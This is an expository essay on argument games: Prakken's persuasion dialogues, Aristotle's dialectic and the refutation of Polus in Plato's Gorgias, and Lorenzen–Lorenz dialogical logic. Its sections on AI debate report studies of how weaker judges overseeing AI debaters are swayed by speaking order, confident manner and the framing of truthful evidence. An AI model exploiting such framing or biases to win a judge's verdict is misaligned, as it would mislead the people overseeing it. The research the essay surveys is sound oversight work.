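# Proponent–Opponent Argument Games as a Check on Truth

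## What an argument game is and when a win counts for truth

A proponent–opponent argument game is a dispute between two players under fixed rules. The Proponent asserts a statement, which logicians call the thesis, and has to defend it. The Opponent challenges the thesis and tries to refute it. The rules determine which moves each player may make, when the dispute ends and who has won.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) traces such games to Greek antiquity, when philosophers examined a thesis through questions and answers. Medieval logicians practised a debate called *obligationes*, in which one disputant tried to force the other to contradict himself. In the twentieth century, Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz built a system of logic out of dialogue games. Since 2018, researchers in artificial intelligence have studied AI debate, in which two AI systems argue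 opposite sides before a weaker judge. A judge is the person or model that decides who won when the rules alone do not. People usually set up such a game to find out whether the thesis is true, but a win does not always show this, and whether it does depends a great deal on the rules.

### A dispute about a car

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* describes a short quarrel between Paul and Olga. Paul claims that his car is safe. This claim is the thesis, and asserting it makes Paul the Proponent. Olga challenges it by asking why, and Paul answers that the car has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one. Her agreement is a concession, a statement one player grants and the other may then use. But she denies that an airbag makes the car safe, and when Paul asks for her reason, she cites newspaper reports of airbags that inflated for no cause. Paul grants that the newspapers printed this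 but objects that they are a poor source on technical matters. Olga leaves the objection unanswered and argues instead that the car has a very high top speed. Paul then takes back his claim.

A play is one run of a game from first move to last, and Olga won this one. It ended on a fact about the car that Paul did not dispute and that either of them could have looked up. She meant her last move as a refutation, an argument that derives the denial of a claim from things its defender has accepted or must accept.

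Prakken records each player's commitments in a public list. A claim or a concession adds a statement to the speaker's list, a retraction removes one, and asking "why?" changes nothing. In the two-player game without a judge in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), the Proponent wins as soon as the Opponent concedes the thesis, and the Opponent wins as soon as the Proponent retracts it. At most one player can win, and the other then loses, so the game is zero-sum.

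The lists record what the players say in public, which may differ from what they believe. Prakken's example is a defendant who knows he is guilty but maintains his innocence. Strictly, then, Olga's win shows only that Paul no longer stands by his claim, not whether the car is safe.

### Why a single win proves little

Paul gave up early. He could have answered that a fast car is dangerous only when someone drives it fast, or asked why top speed should count for more than the airbag. A quicker-witted Proponent might have successfully defended the same thesis without any change in how safe the car was.

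Lorenzen and Lorenz's logic game allows the same accident, although its rules are precise. Put into words, the thesis in one Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example is "it is raining, and if it is raining then it is raining". The second half is trivial, but the first is a claim about the weather, which logic cannot support. The Opponent chooses which half the Proponent must defend, and the Proponent may assert a basic statement only if the Opponent has already asserted it. If she picks the trivial half, she has to grant the "if" part in order to challenge it. She states that it is raining, the Proponent repeats her words, and she loses because she has no move left. If she picks the claim about the weather, the Proponent has nothing to repeat and loses immediately.

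Logicians therefore look for a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does, rather than a win in a single play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* points out that the two players cannot both have one, because if they played their strategies against each other, both would win. Take the thesis that every whole number has a larger one. The Opponent names a number and the Proponent has to name a larger one, so the Proponent can win every play by adding one. If the thesis is instead that some whole number is the largest of all, the Proponent has to name it, and the Opponent can win every play by adding one. The Proponent might still win a play if he says "a trillion" and the Opponent fails to name a larger number, but he has no winning strategy.

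The logician Jaakko Hintikka generalised the pattern. For any sentence about a fixed domain of things that uses only basic predicates and "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", he described a game whose defender has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true. A defender with a winning strategy can win however the opponent plays, and winning a single play does not show that the defender has one. Outside logic, nobody can survey every possible play, so people must judge from one or a few plays by particular players. Such a win is evidence for the thesis roughly to the extent that the loser made the best possible case.

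*Logic and Games* also raises what it calls the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins: what has a player achieved by winning? In the number game the answer is easy. According to the entry, Lorenzen never gave a convincing answer for his own dialogue games. For a game before a judge, one deflating answer is that the winner has pleased the judge. Whether there is a better answer depends on whether the game treats the two sides alike, whether both must accept something as settling their basic disputes, and whether the game keeps out persuasion that has no bearing on truth.

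### Symmetry in four senses

Symmetry, or equal treatment of the two sides, can apply to the players' available moves, penalties, speaking order, or skill. A game can be symmetric in any of these ways without the others.

In the dialogue system Mackenzie published in 1979, both parties' moves follow the same rules, which is why Prakken calls their roles symmetric. Lorenzen and Lorenz's game is nearly symmetric. Both players may attack and defend in the same ways, but only the Proponent is barred from being first to assert a basic statement. Players with the same moves may still have different tasks. *Logical Validity, Bounded Rationality, and Pragma-Dialectics* (2014) describes the Proponent's task as showing that anyone who openly concedes the premises has implicitly conceded the conclusion, while the Opponent holds only that the conclusion may fail in at least one case where the premises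 are true. A win can still be informative when the roles are unequal, because a handicap on the Proponent makes his victory stronger evidence for the thesis, though it also makes his defeat weaker evidence against it.

A player incurs a penalty for making a bad statement. A zero-sum game balances the players' final results, but it doesn't settle whether the Opponent is penalized as heavily as the Proponent for a false claim. In the car dispute, Olga can call on Paul to defend every claim he makes. Her bare "why?" isn't recorded as a commitment, so she can ask it as often as she likes without penalty. Prakken notes that some systems let a player raise a point of order, for instance that the challenger has to show the claim to be unwarranted.

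The order of speaking can affect a judge's decision more than the truth does. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports experiments in which judges picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider, 75% against 32%, in the debates where the experimenters had planted no bias. If the judges always chose one side or the other, the overall figures mean that they chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong, a difference of four percentage points. The experimenters balanced the order across debates, which lets them measure the effect and keeps it from favouring the true side overall, but doesn't remove it from any particular debate.

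Symmetry of skill means that the players argue equally well. AI debate assumes two equally capable systems and relies on the truth being easier to argue for when everything else is equal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) points out that this may fail, because a debater on the wrong side may be convinced that its side is right and argue as effectively as its rival. The judge would then have little basis for choosing between them. AI debate also assumes that the debaters are more capable than the judge, since the judge is there to oversee such systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) varies this gap by changing the judge while keeping the debater fixed.

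### Something both sides must accept

An Opponent can avoid losing, even to an equally matched Proponent, by challenging every answer. In *Assertions Only?*, Bronner (2013) imagines Abe forecasting rain and Bea asking why she should think that's true. Abe replies that the weatherman said so, then that he saw it on television, and Bea asks the same question after each answer. Prakken reports that one can generally prove a dialogue will end only if the rules restrict players to premises from a fixed common stock of knowledge or from their own stocks of beliefs.

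Philosophers disagree about how serious this regress is. Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, defends the view that every assertion needs a defence once someone challenges it, and argues that the regress this threatens is harmless. His opponents, the dialectical foundationalists, exempt some propositions from bare requests for reasons. Rescorla may well be right about conversation, which can end without a result, but a game has to produce a winner, so an endless run of "why?" is a defect in a game.

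Bronner proposes stopping the run of challenges by showing something, without exempting any assertion from challenge. If Bea doubts that a pocket watch is broken, its owner can take it out and let her look. She cannot then ask what justifies the watch, because a watch is neither true nor false. An empty cookie jar and a trail of crumbs leading to Billy's room can similarly support the claim that Billy has been at the cookies, though they only make it likely. Bronner admits that showing things doesn't answer the challenge "why think that's relevant?" In the car dispute, for example, Paul and Olga can read the same top speed in the handbook and still disagree about whether it makes the car unsafe.

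An argument game therefore needs a shared reference, something both sides must accept as settling a basic dispute. It may be a concession, an experiment, a quoted text or a judge's ruling. In a legal dispute, it includes the law in force. A shared reference can end the regress, but it does not by itself connect the result to the truth. If Paul and Olga both start from the belief that red cars never crash, Paul can win the argument that his car will never crash by showing that it is red. Siegel and Biro raise this kind of objection to pragma-dialectics, a theory that evaluates arguments by rules for critical discussion. They argue that a conclusion can count as reasonable relative to starting points the disputants chose for themselves and still be patently unreasonable to believe.

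### Rules or a judge

Illegitimate persuasion is any move that influences the outcome by means unrelated to whether the claim is true. Theorists of critical discussion bar authority, seduction and force for this reason. The damage these moves can do depends on who or what decides the winner.

In some games, the rules determine the winner. The number game is the clearest example, since no threat can make seven larger than eight. The rules also settle the car dispute, because only Paul's retraction can end it. But if Olga is Paul's employer, or just keeps pressing him, he may retract for reasons unrelated to cars, and his retraction would still end the dispute.

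Other games need a judge. Prakken gives the example of a criminal trial, where a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout. A judge keeps a stubborn player from escaping defeat by never conceding anything, but whatever sways the judge also sways the result, such as a confident manner or the first turn to speak. Barring lies does not remove the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, so that the overseer verifies the right proposition but still accepts the interpretation a debater chose. Keeping out illegitimate persuasion is a minor concern when the rules alone determine the winner, at least if no one can bully a player into conceding, but it may be the hardest of the three conditions to meet when a judge decides.

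Researchers study AI debate, despite its dependence on a judge, because AI systems may do work that their supervisors cannot fully check. Methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight. A supervisor who cannot check the work may still be able to follow a dispute about it. For example, someone who could never audit a long program can often tell whether a single line is wrong once a critic has pointed to it. Debate reduces a hard question, step by step, to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats a debate protocol as the rules of a game, which constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments.

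Debate does not always help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge model on code and logic tasks. It compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Debate did better in three pairings. In those three, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In the other two, debate made no difference to the results, and the judges did far less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

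## Greek question-and-answer contests: refutation from the answerer's own admissions

Greek philosophers practised argument as a contest between an answerer (the Proponent), who upholds a thesis, and a questioner (the Opponent), who tries to make him contradict it. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions and may build her case only from what the answerer grants. The Proponent in Lorenzen and Lorenz's logic game depends on the other player's statements in the same way, so in this respect the Greek questioner matches the modern Proponent.

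Aristotle's *Topics* advises both players, and Kapantais and Karamanolis's *The Implicit Commitment to Truth in Dialectical Games* reconstructs the rules behind that advice. The answerer begins with a single commitment, his thesis. Each "yes" commits him to the statement in the question, and each "no" commits him to its denial. The questioner wins if she gets him to accept the denial of his thesis within a set number of questions. Otherwise, the answerer wins. Both players can appeal to his concessions, while asking a question doesn't commit her to anything.

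An answerer who remembers his replies will never contradict himself in response to a plain question. Suppose he maintains that no bird swims, and has granted that penguins are birds and that penguins swim. If the questioner asks whether some bird swims, he says no. She has to ask instead whether it follows from what he has granted that some bird swims. To say no, he must explain why it doesn't follow. If he admits that it does, he loses. Kapantais and Karamanolis call this second kind of question a "sequitur question", and stress that his admission decides the contest whether or not the conclusion really follows.

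### What Socrates refuses to count as refutation

Plato's *Gorgias*, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation, contains a contest of this kind between Socrates and Polus, a young pupil of the orator Gorgias. They start with rhetoric. Gorgias has already agreed that an orator can be more convincing than a doctor about health, but only before people who know nothing about it. Socrates tells Polus that rhetoric is a knack of giving pleasure and a branch of flattery, along with cookery, personal adornment and sophistry. Each imitates a genuine art, as cookery imitates medicine and rhetoric imitates justice. Flatterers aim at what is pleasant, ignore what is best and cannot explain why their methods work. Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys over which of them understood food, the doctor would starve to death.

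Socrates delivers this in a long speech, although he has forbidden Polus to make long speeches. He admits that this may look absurd, but says in his defense that Polus could not understand his short answers. He does let Polus choose whether to ask or answer, so the two can switch roles, even if Socrates mostly controls the terms.

Socrates and Polus then discuss whether a wrongdoer can be happy. Socrates holds that doing wrong is the greatest of evils and worse than suffering it. Polus thinks a child could refute this, and he cites Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother. Polus finds it ridiculous to call such a man the most wretched of the Macedonians.

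Socrates replies that he doesn't grant a single point of this. He complains that Polus is trying to refute him as people do in the law courts, by producing many reputable witnesses. He suggests that Polus could call the politician Nicias and his brothers, Aristocrates, or the whole house of Pericles, but says that false witnesses can defeat a man who is telling the truth. Socrates wants only Polus as his witness, and he says that neither of them has achieved anything until he has the other's agreement.

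Polus next describes a man who plots to become a despot and fails. His captors rack him, castrate him, burn out his eyes, torture his wife and children in front of him, and finally crucify him or burn him in pitch. Polus asks whether this man is happier than if he had succeeded. Socrates says that Polus is trying to frighten him instead of refuting him. When Polus laughs at his answer, Socrates calls this yet another form of refutation, laughing at a statement instead of disproving it. Polus then tells him to ask anyone present, but Socrates declines to take a vote. Modern rules for critical discussion bar similar moves.

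Socrates is a little hard on Polus here. Polus's picture does contain an argument, and Socrates answers it by saying that neither man is happy and that the one who escapes punishment is the more wretched. Widespread disagreement is also some evidence against a claim, even if it cannot settle the matter. Socrates himself appeals to common opinion when he says that the whole world really agrees with him, and he later cites "the mass of mankind" to support one of his premises.

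### The argument Polus loses

Socrates now asks the questions. Polus answers that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but doing it is more shameful. (Lamb translates *aischron*, the Greek word for "shameful", as "foul"; its opposite, *kalon*, covers both the beautiful and the noble.) Socrates suggests that the more shameful must also be the worse. Polus denies this because he holds that the shameful and the bad are different.

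To connect them, Socrates asks what makes anything fine. A body is fine, he proposes, because it is useful for some purpose or because it delights the person looking at it. Polus can think of no other reason, and he agrees that shapes, colours, sounds, laws and studies are likewise fine because of pleasure or benefit. He even praises the definition. What is shameful must then be so because of the opposites, pain or badness, and the argument runs as follows:

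1. The more shameful of two things is more painful, or worse, or both.
2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
3. So doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both.
4. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

Polus grants the first, second and fourth steps, and he agrees that the others follow. Socrates then asks whether anyone would choose the greater evil, and Polus replies, "I think not, by this argument at least."

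### Painful to whom?

Gregory Vlastos attacked this refutation in "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967), and *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (Pakaluk 2005) explains his objection. Whatever is painful is painful to someone, and Socrates got Polus to accept the first step with examples of things that please the people who see, hear or contemplate them. On that reading, the more shameful of two things is either worse, or more painful to observers. The fourth step should then compare how observers feel about the two cases, but Socrates asks whether wrongdoers feel more pain than their victims.

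Vlastos thought the question about observers had no clear answer. Polus could plausibly have said that most people find a prospering villain more painful to contemplate than a suffering innocent, because resentment comes more easily than pity. Doing wrong would then be more shameful because it pains observers more, and it need not be worse. Vlastos called Socrates's victory "hollow" and believed Plato himself had missed the fault.

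Pakaluk answered the objection three days later in *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005). If we feel pain at an act because we judge it shameful, that pain cannot be our reason for judging it shameful. The pain in the definition must therefore lie in doing or suffering the act itself, and the victim plainly has more of that pain. Read this way, the argument is valid even if Polus accepted the definition for poor reasons. Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi, in *The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016), calls the argument incomplete rather than fallacious, because one of its main premises needs a defence. Socrates supplies that defence later in the dialogue, and whether the argument convinces depends on accepting it. According to Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, Irwin and Santas side with Vlastos, while Kahn, Berman and Johnson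 defend the argument's validity.

The fourth step looks unsound as a move in the contest, though Pakaluk may well have found a valid argument in the passage. A questioner may use only what the answerer grants, and Socrates never asked Polus whether onlookers' pain counts. In the one example where Socrates said whose pleasure he meant, it was the beholder's. He won with the step because Polus didn't object to it.

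Callicles, another speaker in the dialogue, complains instead that Polus meant only that doing wrong is more shameful by convention, and that Socrates treated this as a claim about what is shameful by nature. If so, the second step no longer connects with the first. Roberts thinks this gives Polus too much credit, since there is little sign that he had this distinction in mind. Callicles also says that people contradict themselves when they are ashamed to say what they think. If shame did produce Polus's concession, then public opinion, which Socrates had refused to accept as evidence, still influenced the result.

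Even a flawless version of the argument would refute Polus without proving the conclusion. Roberts points out that Polus would have to give up either one of the three things he granted or his belief that doing wrong is not worse. Socrates nevertheless announces that he spoke the truth. Callicles, who denies that doing wrong is more shameful by nature, can reject the conclusion without contradicting himself. James Doyle, commenting on Pakaluk's reply, argues that Socrates has exposed something important even if his argument is invalid: someone who thinks a tyrant's life is best is only paying lip service to convention when he calls injustice shameful. That is a good reason to distrust Polus's opinions as a set, but it doesn't establish which of them is false.

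### Aristotle's definition and the sham refutations

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle sets out to distinguish real refutations from apparent ones. He argues that there are fewer words than things, so one word must stand for several. He compares words to the counters used in arithmetic and says that people who handle either clumsily are easy to cheat.

Aristotle defines a refutation as reasoning that leads to the contradictory of a given conclusion. It must follow necessarily from what the answerer has granted, without assuming the point at issue. It must also deny exactly what the answerer asserted, under the same name and in the same respect, relation, manner and time. If Vlastos is right, Socrates' argument against Polus fails because it doesn't keep the same relation: "painful" first means painful for the observer, then painful for the person involved.

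Aristotle lists thirteen kinds of sham refutation. The first six in this table depend on language and the other seven do not.

| Kind | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A word has two meanings, as "learn" can mean to understand or to acquire knowledge. |
| Amphiboly | A phrase has two readings: in "speaking of the silent", either the speaker or the subject may be silent. |
| Combination | The questioner joins words that belong apart: a man who is sitting can walk, so he can walk while sitting. |
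| Division | The questioner separates words that belong together: five is two and three, so it is both even and odd. |
| Accent | A different pronunciation changes the meaning, which happens more easily in writing than in speech. |
| Form of expression | Similar grammar hides a difference: "flourishing" looks like "cutting" but names a condition, not an action. |
| Accident | The questioner transfers an incidental attribute: Coriscus differs from Socrates, who is a man, so Coriscus differs from a man. |
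| Dropped qualification | What holds in one respect becomes true outright: people have opinions about what is not, so what is not is. |
| Ignorance of refutation | The supposed contradiction omits a condition: two is double one but not double three, so it is double and not double. |
| Consequent | The questioner reverses an "if": rain wets the ground, so wet ground proves rain. |
| Assuming the point | The questioner uses the conclusion as a premise. |
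| False cause | The questioner blames the thesis for an absurdity that arises without it. |
| Many questions | One question hides two: "Is the whole good or bad?", when part is good and part is bad. |

One of Aristotle's examples of ambiguity argues that evils are good. The questioner gets the answerer to agree that what needs to be is good, and then that evils need to be. It seems to follow that evils are good. But "needs to be" means "ought to happen" in the first premise and "is bound to happen" in the second. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but there is no single sense in which both support the conclusion.

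The false cause is harder to catch, because most of the reasoning may be sound. Suppose the thesis is that the soul and life are the same. The questioner argues that death is a form of perishing and the contrary of life. Since coming-to-be is the contrary of perishing, life must be a form of coming-to-be. Aristotle treats this result as impossible, and the questioner concludes that the soul and life are not the same. But the impossibility follows from the premises about life and death alone. It would remain even if the answerer gave up his thesis, so it doesn't refute the thesis. Aristotle remarks that questioners themselves often fail to notice this.

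Aristotle argues that all thirteen kinds of fallacy break some part of the definition of refutation. He also observes that people without expertise often refute experts by exploiting accidental attributes. The experts can't draw the needed distinction in time, so they either agree or seem to have agreed.

### The players' duties

In the *Topics*, Aristotle gives the two players opposite jobs. The questioner should lead the answerer to state the most extravagant paradoxes that necessarily follow from his position. The answerer should make it appear that these are the fault of the position, not of himself. Aristotle distinguishes the mistake of adopting a wrong position from that of failing to maintain it properly. Even when a competent answerer loses, the problem may be one of his concessions rather than his thesis.

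To defend a thesis competently, an answerer should first try attacking it himself. He should also avoid theses that people generally reject, such as the claim that nothing moves. During the contest he should grant any premise that is more widely accepted than the conclusion the questioner wants. If she supports a generalisation with many instances, he should accept it unless he has a counterexample or a counter-argument. These two rules stop him from escaping defeat by challenging every answer, as Bea could in Bronner's dialogue, but they do so by giving common opinion some of the authority that Socrates denied it.

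Aristotle justifies these demands by treating discussion as a common task. A questioner who argues contentiously is a bad partner in that task, and so is an answerer who refuses to grant the obvious. People who merely compete have no common goal, since only one of them can win. Aristotle therefore judges the argument separately from the person who made it. If the answerer is obstructive, the questioner may produce a bad argument and still have argued as well as anyone could against him. Aristotle also faults an argument that takes more steps than it needs, because the extra length hides the ground on which it depends.

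### Whether the contest aims at truth

Aristotle says that people hold these contests for practice and examination, not instruction. A player must therefore sometimes argue for a false conclusion or refute a true thesis, and may need false premises to do it. The *Topics* also recommends some trickery. Kapantais and Karamanolis cite passages where the questioner hides damaging premises among irrelevant ones, or uses an ambiguity that the answerer isn't skilled enough with language to notice.

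The French scholar Jacques Brunschwig concluded in 1984 that Aristotle's dialectic has "no serious concern for truth", though according to Kapantais and Karamanolis he still found the contests philosophically interesting. A Portuguese-language article, *Vencedores e derrotados no debate dialético de acordo com Aristóteles* (2024), explains that he took the contest to be a game without winners and losers, relying on the passage about the common task and on the idea that the players are testing whether a proposition is consistent. Kapantais and Karamanolis report that he granted this conflict-free view may seem unrealistic to modern readers. The 2024 article objects that the view makes Aristotle's advice on deception hard to explain. That seems right, since a questioner who only wanted to test a proposition would have little reason to hide her premises.

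Kapantais and Karamanolis accept that the players need not care whether the thesis is true, but argue that both must accept a standard of valid inference, an agreement they call the "bilateral consensus on validity". An answerer who accepts an argument's premises and accepts its form as valid must also accept its conclusion. Without this agreement, he could always avoid defeat by rejecting any inference that threatened him.

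They support the claim by imagining two players of equal skill who know every truth and every argument for or against an inference. If nothing followed necessarily from anything else, the answerer would always have a good reply to a sequitur question. Both players would know this, so neither would agree to be the questioner, and the contest would be as pointless as noughts and crosses between adults. Anyone who takes part seriously must therefore believe that some conclusions follow, whether people like it or not, from what they have granted.

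This commits the players to truth only conditionally, since a valid inference guarantees a true conclusion only when its premises are true. Kapantais and Karamanolis concede that it also leaves the players free to lie about which inferences are valid. A questioner who persuades the answerer to accept an invalid one has kept to the agreement and wins. Kapantais and Karamanolis also allow that real players who don't believe in validity might still compete for exercise, to pass the time or to show off, as long as they pretend to believe in it.

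## Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogue games for logic

In 1958 the German philosopher and mathematician Paul Lorenzen proposed setting the rules of a dispute first and using them to determine what follows from what. In Aristotle's contests, by contrast, the players already had a standard of valid inference. Lorenzen presented his proposal at a congress in Venice in a paper called *Logik und Agon* ("Logic and Contest"), and his pupil Kuno Lorenz helped him develop it into a system of logic.

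### Meaning as attack and defence

Lorenzen was trying to solve a problem in the foundations of mathematics. The philosopher Erik Krabbe, in *Dialogue Logic Restituted* (2001), explains that Lorenzen sided with the constructivists, who accept a mathematical claim only when someone can supply the construction or proof behind it. But he found no satisfactory account of which statements count as constructive. One account admitted only statements that a known procedure can settle. A broader one admitted any statement for which people can check whether a proposed proof is a proof. Lorenzen thought both were too narrow. He suggested starting with these checkable statements and adding any statement built from them that people can dispute under rules that guarantee a winner and a loser.

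Suppose someone claims that an endless series contains a number with some unusual property, and nobody knows how to decide whether it does. Two people can still argue about the claim in an orderly way, because the challenger can ask for the number, the defender can name one, and both can check it. On this approach, as Krabbe explains, understanding a sentence requires knowing how to challenge it and how to answer the challenge.

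Lorenz later turned this into a definition, in which a proposition is anything that can open a game that always ends, after finitely many moves, with one player winning and the other losing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dialogical logic points out, the result of such a play doesn't show whether the proposition is true.

Lorenzen's secondary aim was to justify intuitionistic logic, which many constructivists use. An intuitionist asserts "A or B" only if she can show which one holds. Lorenzen later extended the project well beyond mathematics with the Erlangen school, a group of mainly German philosophers who also set out conditions for rational dialogue.

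### The rules

One set of rules gives the meaning of the logical words. Each rule describes how to challenge and defend a statement of a certain form.

| Statement | Challenge | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The challenger picks a half and asks for it. | The defender states that half. |
| A or B | The challenger asks for a half without picking one. | The defender picks a half and states it. |
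| If A then B | The challenger states A. | The defender states B. |
| Not A | The challenger states A. | There is no defence. |
| Everything is F | The challenger names a thing. | The defender states that this thing is F. |
| Something is F | The challenger asks for an example. | The defender names a thing and states that it is F. |

When a player asserts an "and" statement, the challenger chooses which half the player must defend, but with "or" the player chooses. Likewise, the challenger chooses the instance for "everything", and the player chooses it for "something". The challenger attacks "not A" by asserting A. The player cannot answer this directly, but can challenge A in turn if it contains logical words.

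The remaining rules govern the course of a play. Logicians call them structural rules, and the standard version has four basic ones:

- The Proponent opens by stating the thesis. The Opponent and then the Proponent each choose a whole number as a limit on repetition.
- The players then take turns, and every move challenges a statement by the other player or answers a challenge. Neither may challenge the same statement more often than the number he or she chose.
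- The Proponent may make a basic statement, one without logical words, only if the Opponent has already made it.
- A player who has no permitted move when his or her turn comes loses.

Neither player can challenge a basic statement. The limit on repetition keeps every play finite, so there is always a winner. Choosing a high limit rarely helps, since a player who can answer a challenge once can usually answer it again in the same way.

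### Winning a play and being able to win every play

Let *p* stand for "it is raining" and *q* for "it is windy", and let the thesis be (*p* and *q*) → *p*, which means "if it is raining and windy, then it is raining". The Opponent challenges this "if" by stating its first part, "it is raining and windy". The Proponent must defend it by stating the second part, "it is raining", but he may not do so yet, because she has stated it only as half of a longer sentence. He therefore challenges her sentence by asking for its left half, and she has to answer "it is raining". Now he can repeat her words as his defence, and she has no move left.

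The Proponent wins, and the Opponent could not have done better. If she had allowed herself more repetitions, she could only have repeated her request and received the same reply.

By comparison, the Opponent's first challenge alone decides the result for the earlier thesis about rain, *p* and (*p* → *p*), which the Proponent could win by luck. He wins if she asks for the right half and loses at once if she asks for the left.

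The Proponent can also blunder and lose with a valid thesis. The thesis (*p* and *q*) or (*p* → *p*) is valid because its right half is. Suppose the Opponent asks for a half and the Proponent picks (*p* and *q*). She then asks for the left part, *p*, and he loses because he can't assert *p* unless she has asserted it first. He would have won if he had picked (*p* → *p*). So a single play, won or lost, doesn't show whether a thesis is valid.

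Winning a play cannot be the same as validity, for a more general reason. Every play is finite, so anyone can tell who won it. If a won play were enough for validity, the players could find out whether any sentence is valid by playing. But no mechanical procedure can determine this for every sentence built with the six logical words in the table.

Validity instead corresponds to a winning strategy for the Proponent, which one can picture as a tree. At each of the Opponent's turns, the tree has a branch for every move she might make, but at each of the Proponent's turns it has only the move he plans to make. For the thesis (*p* → *p*) and (*q* → *q*), the tree starts with two branches, one for each half she might ask for. On both, he waits for her to make the basic statement and then repeats it. Every branch of a winning strategy for the Proponent ends with him repeating a basic statement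 she has made.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Walter Felscher with the first correct and complete proof, in 1985, that the Proponent has a winning strategy in the intuitionistic game exactly when the thesis has a proof in a standard intuitionistic proof system. Nicolas Clerbout proved the corresponding result in 2014 for classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, whose game uses a slightly different turn rule. In that game the Proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is valid, meaning true whatever its basic statements say and whether or not they are true. A winning strategy is therefore a far stronger guarantee of truth than any real debate provides, but it exists only for theses that are true by their form.

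The guarantee also applies only when the Proponent has a winning strategy. One of the players always has one, so the Opponent has one whenever the Proponent doesn't. Her strategy shows only that logic alone cannot establish the thesis, which may still be true. For example, she can beat "it is raining and windy" by asking for either half. She can also beat its denial, "it is not both raining and windy", by stating that it is both. The Proponent can then make her state the halves one at a time, but he has nothing to use them for. She wins against both theses, even though one of them must be true.

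### Whether a player may go back to an earlier answer

The thesis *p* or not *p*, "it is raining or it is not raining", shows that the turn rule can decide who wins. In the intuitionistic game a player may answer only the latest challenge that is still unanswered, and may answer each challenge only once. The Opponent asks the Proponent to assert one half of the thesis. He cannot say that it is raining, so he says that it is not. She challenges this by stating that it is raining. There is no defence for "not", and her statement is basic, so he cannot challenge it either. Her statement would now let him say that it is raining, but he has already answered her first challenge, so he loses.

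The classical rule lets him use it, because a player may answer an earlier challenge again, as long as he stays within the limit he chose at the beginning. If he chose two, he goes back to her request for a half and changes his answer to "it is raining", which she has now said herself. She has no move left, so he wins.

An intuitionist would say that the Proponent never showed which half holds. He asserted one half, waited for the Opponent to contradict it, and then switched to the other. A classical logician would reply that one of the halves must hold whether or not the Proponent can tell which. The game describes this disagreement precisely, but I doubt it can settle the matter, because each side can choose the turn rule that gives the result it wants.

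Krabbe's account of the history supports this. He notes that Lorenzen himself pointed out, in his first paper on the subject, that a change in the rules produces classical logic, which some critics thought was a setback for him. Krabbe adds, with some irony, that researchers at least want their dialogue rules to yield a well-known logic, so that they can prove a theorem about it and publish.

In the intuitionistic game, the Opponent can stop the Proponent from establishing *p* or not *p*, but she cannot successfully maintain its denial. Rahman (2022), in *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules*, observes that the Proponent can win the double denial, "it is not the case that not (*p* or not *p*)", if he may challenge one of her statements twice. She has to open by stating "not (*p* or not *p*)", which he challenges by stating "*p* or not *p*". The play then runs as before until she says that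 it is raining. He now challenges her opening statement again with the same words. When she asks for a half this time, he answers that it is raining, and she has no move left.

According to Rahman, the two games also answer an objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that someone who rejects a classical law about "not" has merely changed the subject. The games use the same table for "or" and "not" and differ only in when a player may return to an earlier challenge. Quine could reply that this rule is part of what the words mean. The reply has some force, because logicians in this tradition call what the structural rules contribute "global meaning".

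### Why the table ignores who is speaking

The rules in the table apply to both players alike. If either player says "A and B", the other may pick a half and ask for it. Rahman and Redmond (2016), in *Armonía Dialógica*, argue that a dispute would make no sense if a logical word changed its meaning with the speaker. They use this kind of symmetry to explain what is wrong with "tonk", a connective that the philosopher Arthur Prior invented in 1960.

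Prior gave tonk two rules of inference: one may infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Together they lead from any statement to any other. For example, from "it is raining" one may infer "it is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that, "the moon is made of cheese". Prior was attacking the view that rules of inference are enough to give a logical word its meaning, because he thought that view would make tonk a perfectly good word.

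The usual answer is that the rules for using a word must match the rules for introducing it, a requirement that the philosopher Michael Dummett called harmony. One should be able to infer from a statement exactly what was needed to establish it. "And" passes the test, since it takes both A and B to establish "A and B", and one can infer either from it. Tonk fails because one can establish "A tonk B" from A alone and then infer B from it.

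In the dialogue game, a single rule for "and" produces both halves of this match. When the Proponent says "A and B", the Opponent picks the half, so he needs to be able to defend both. When she says it, he picks the half, so he can get whichever he needs. For tonk no single rule will do:

- If the defender has to state A, the Proponent can defend "A tonk B" when he has A, but he can only get A from the Opponent when she says it, never B.
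- If the defender has to state B, he can get B from her, but having A no longer helps him defend "A tonk B".
- If the defender picks, tonk is just "or", and she can answer with A when he wants B.
- If the challenger picks, tonk is just "and", and he needs both A and B to defend it.

To get Prior's tonk, the rule would have to let the Proponent answer with A and force the Opponent to answer with B. The rules in the table can't depend on who is speaking.

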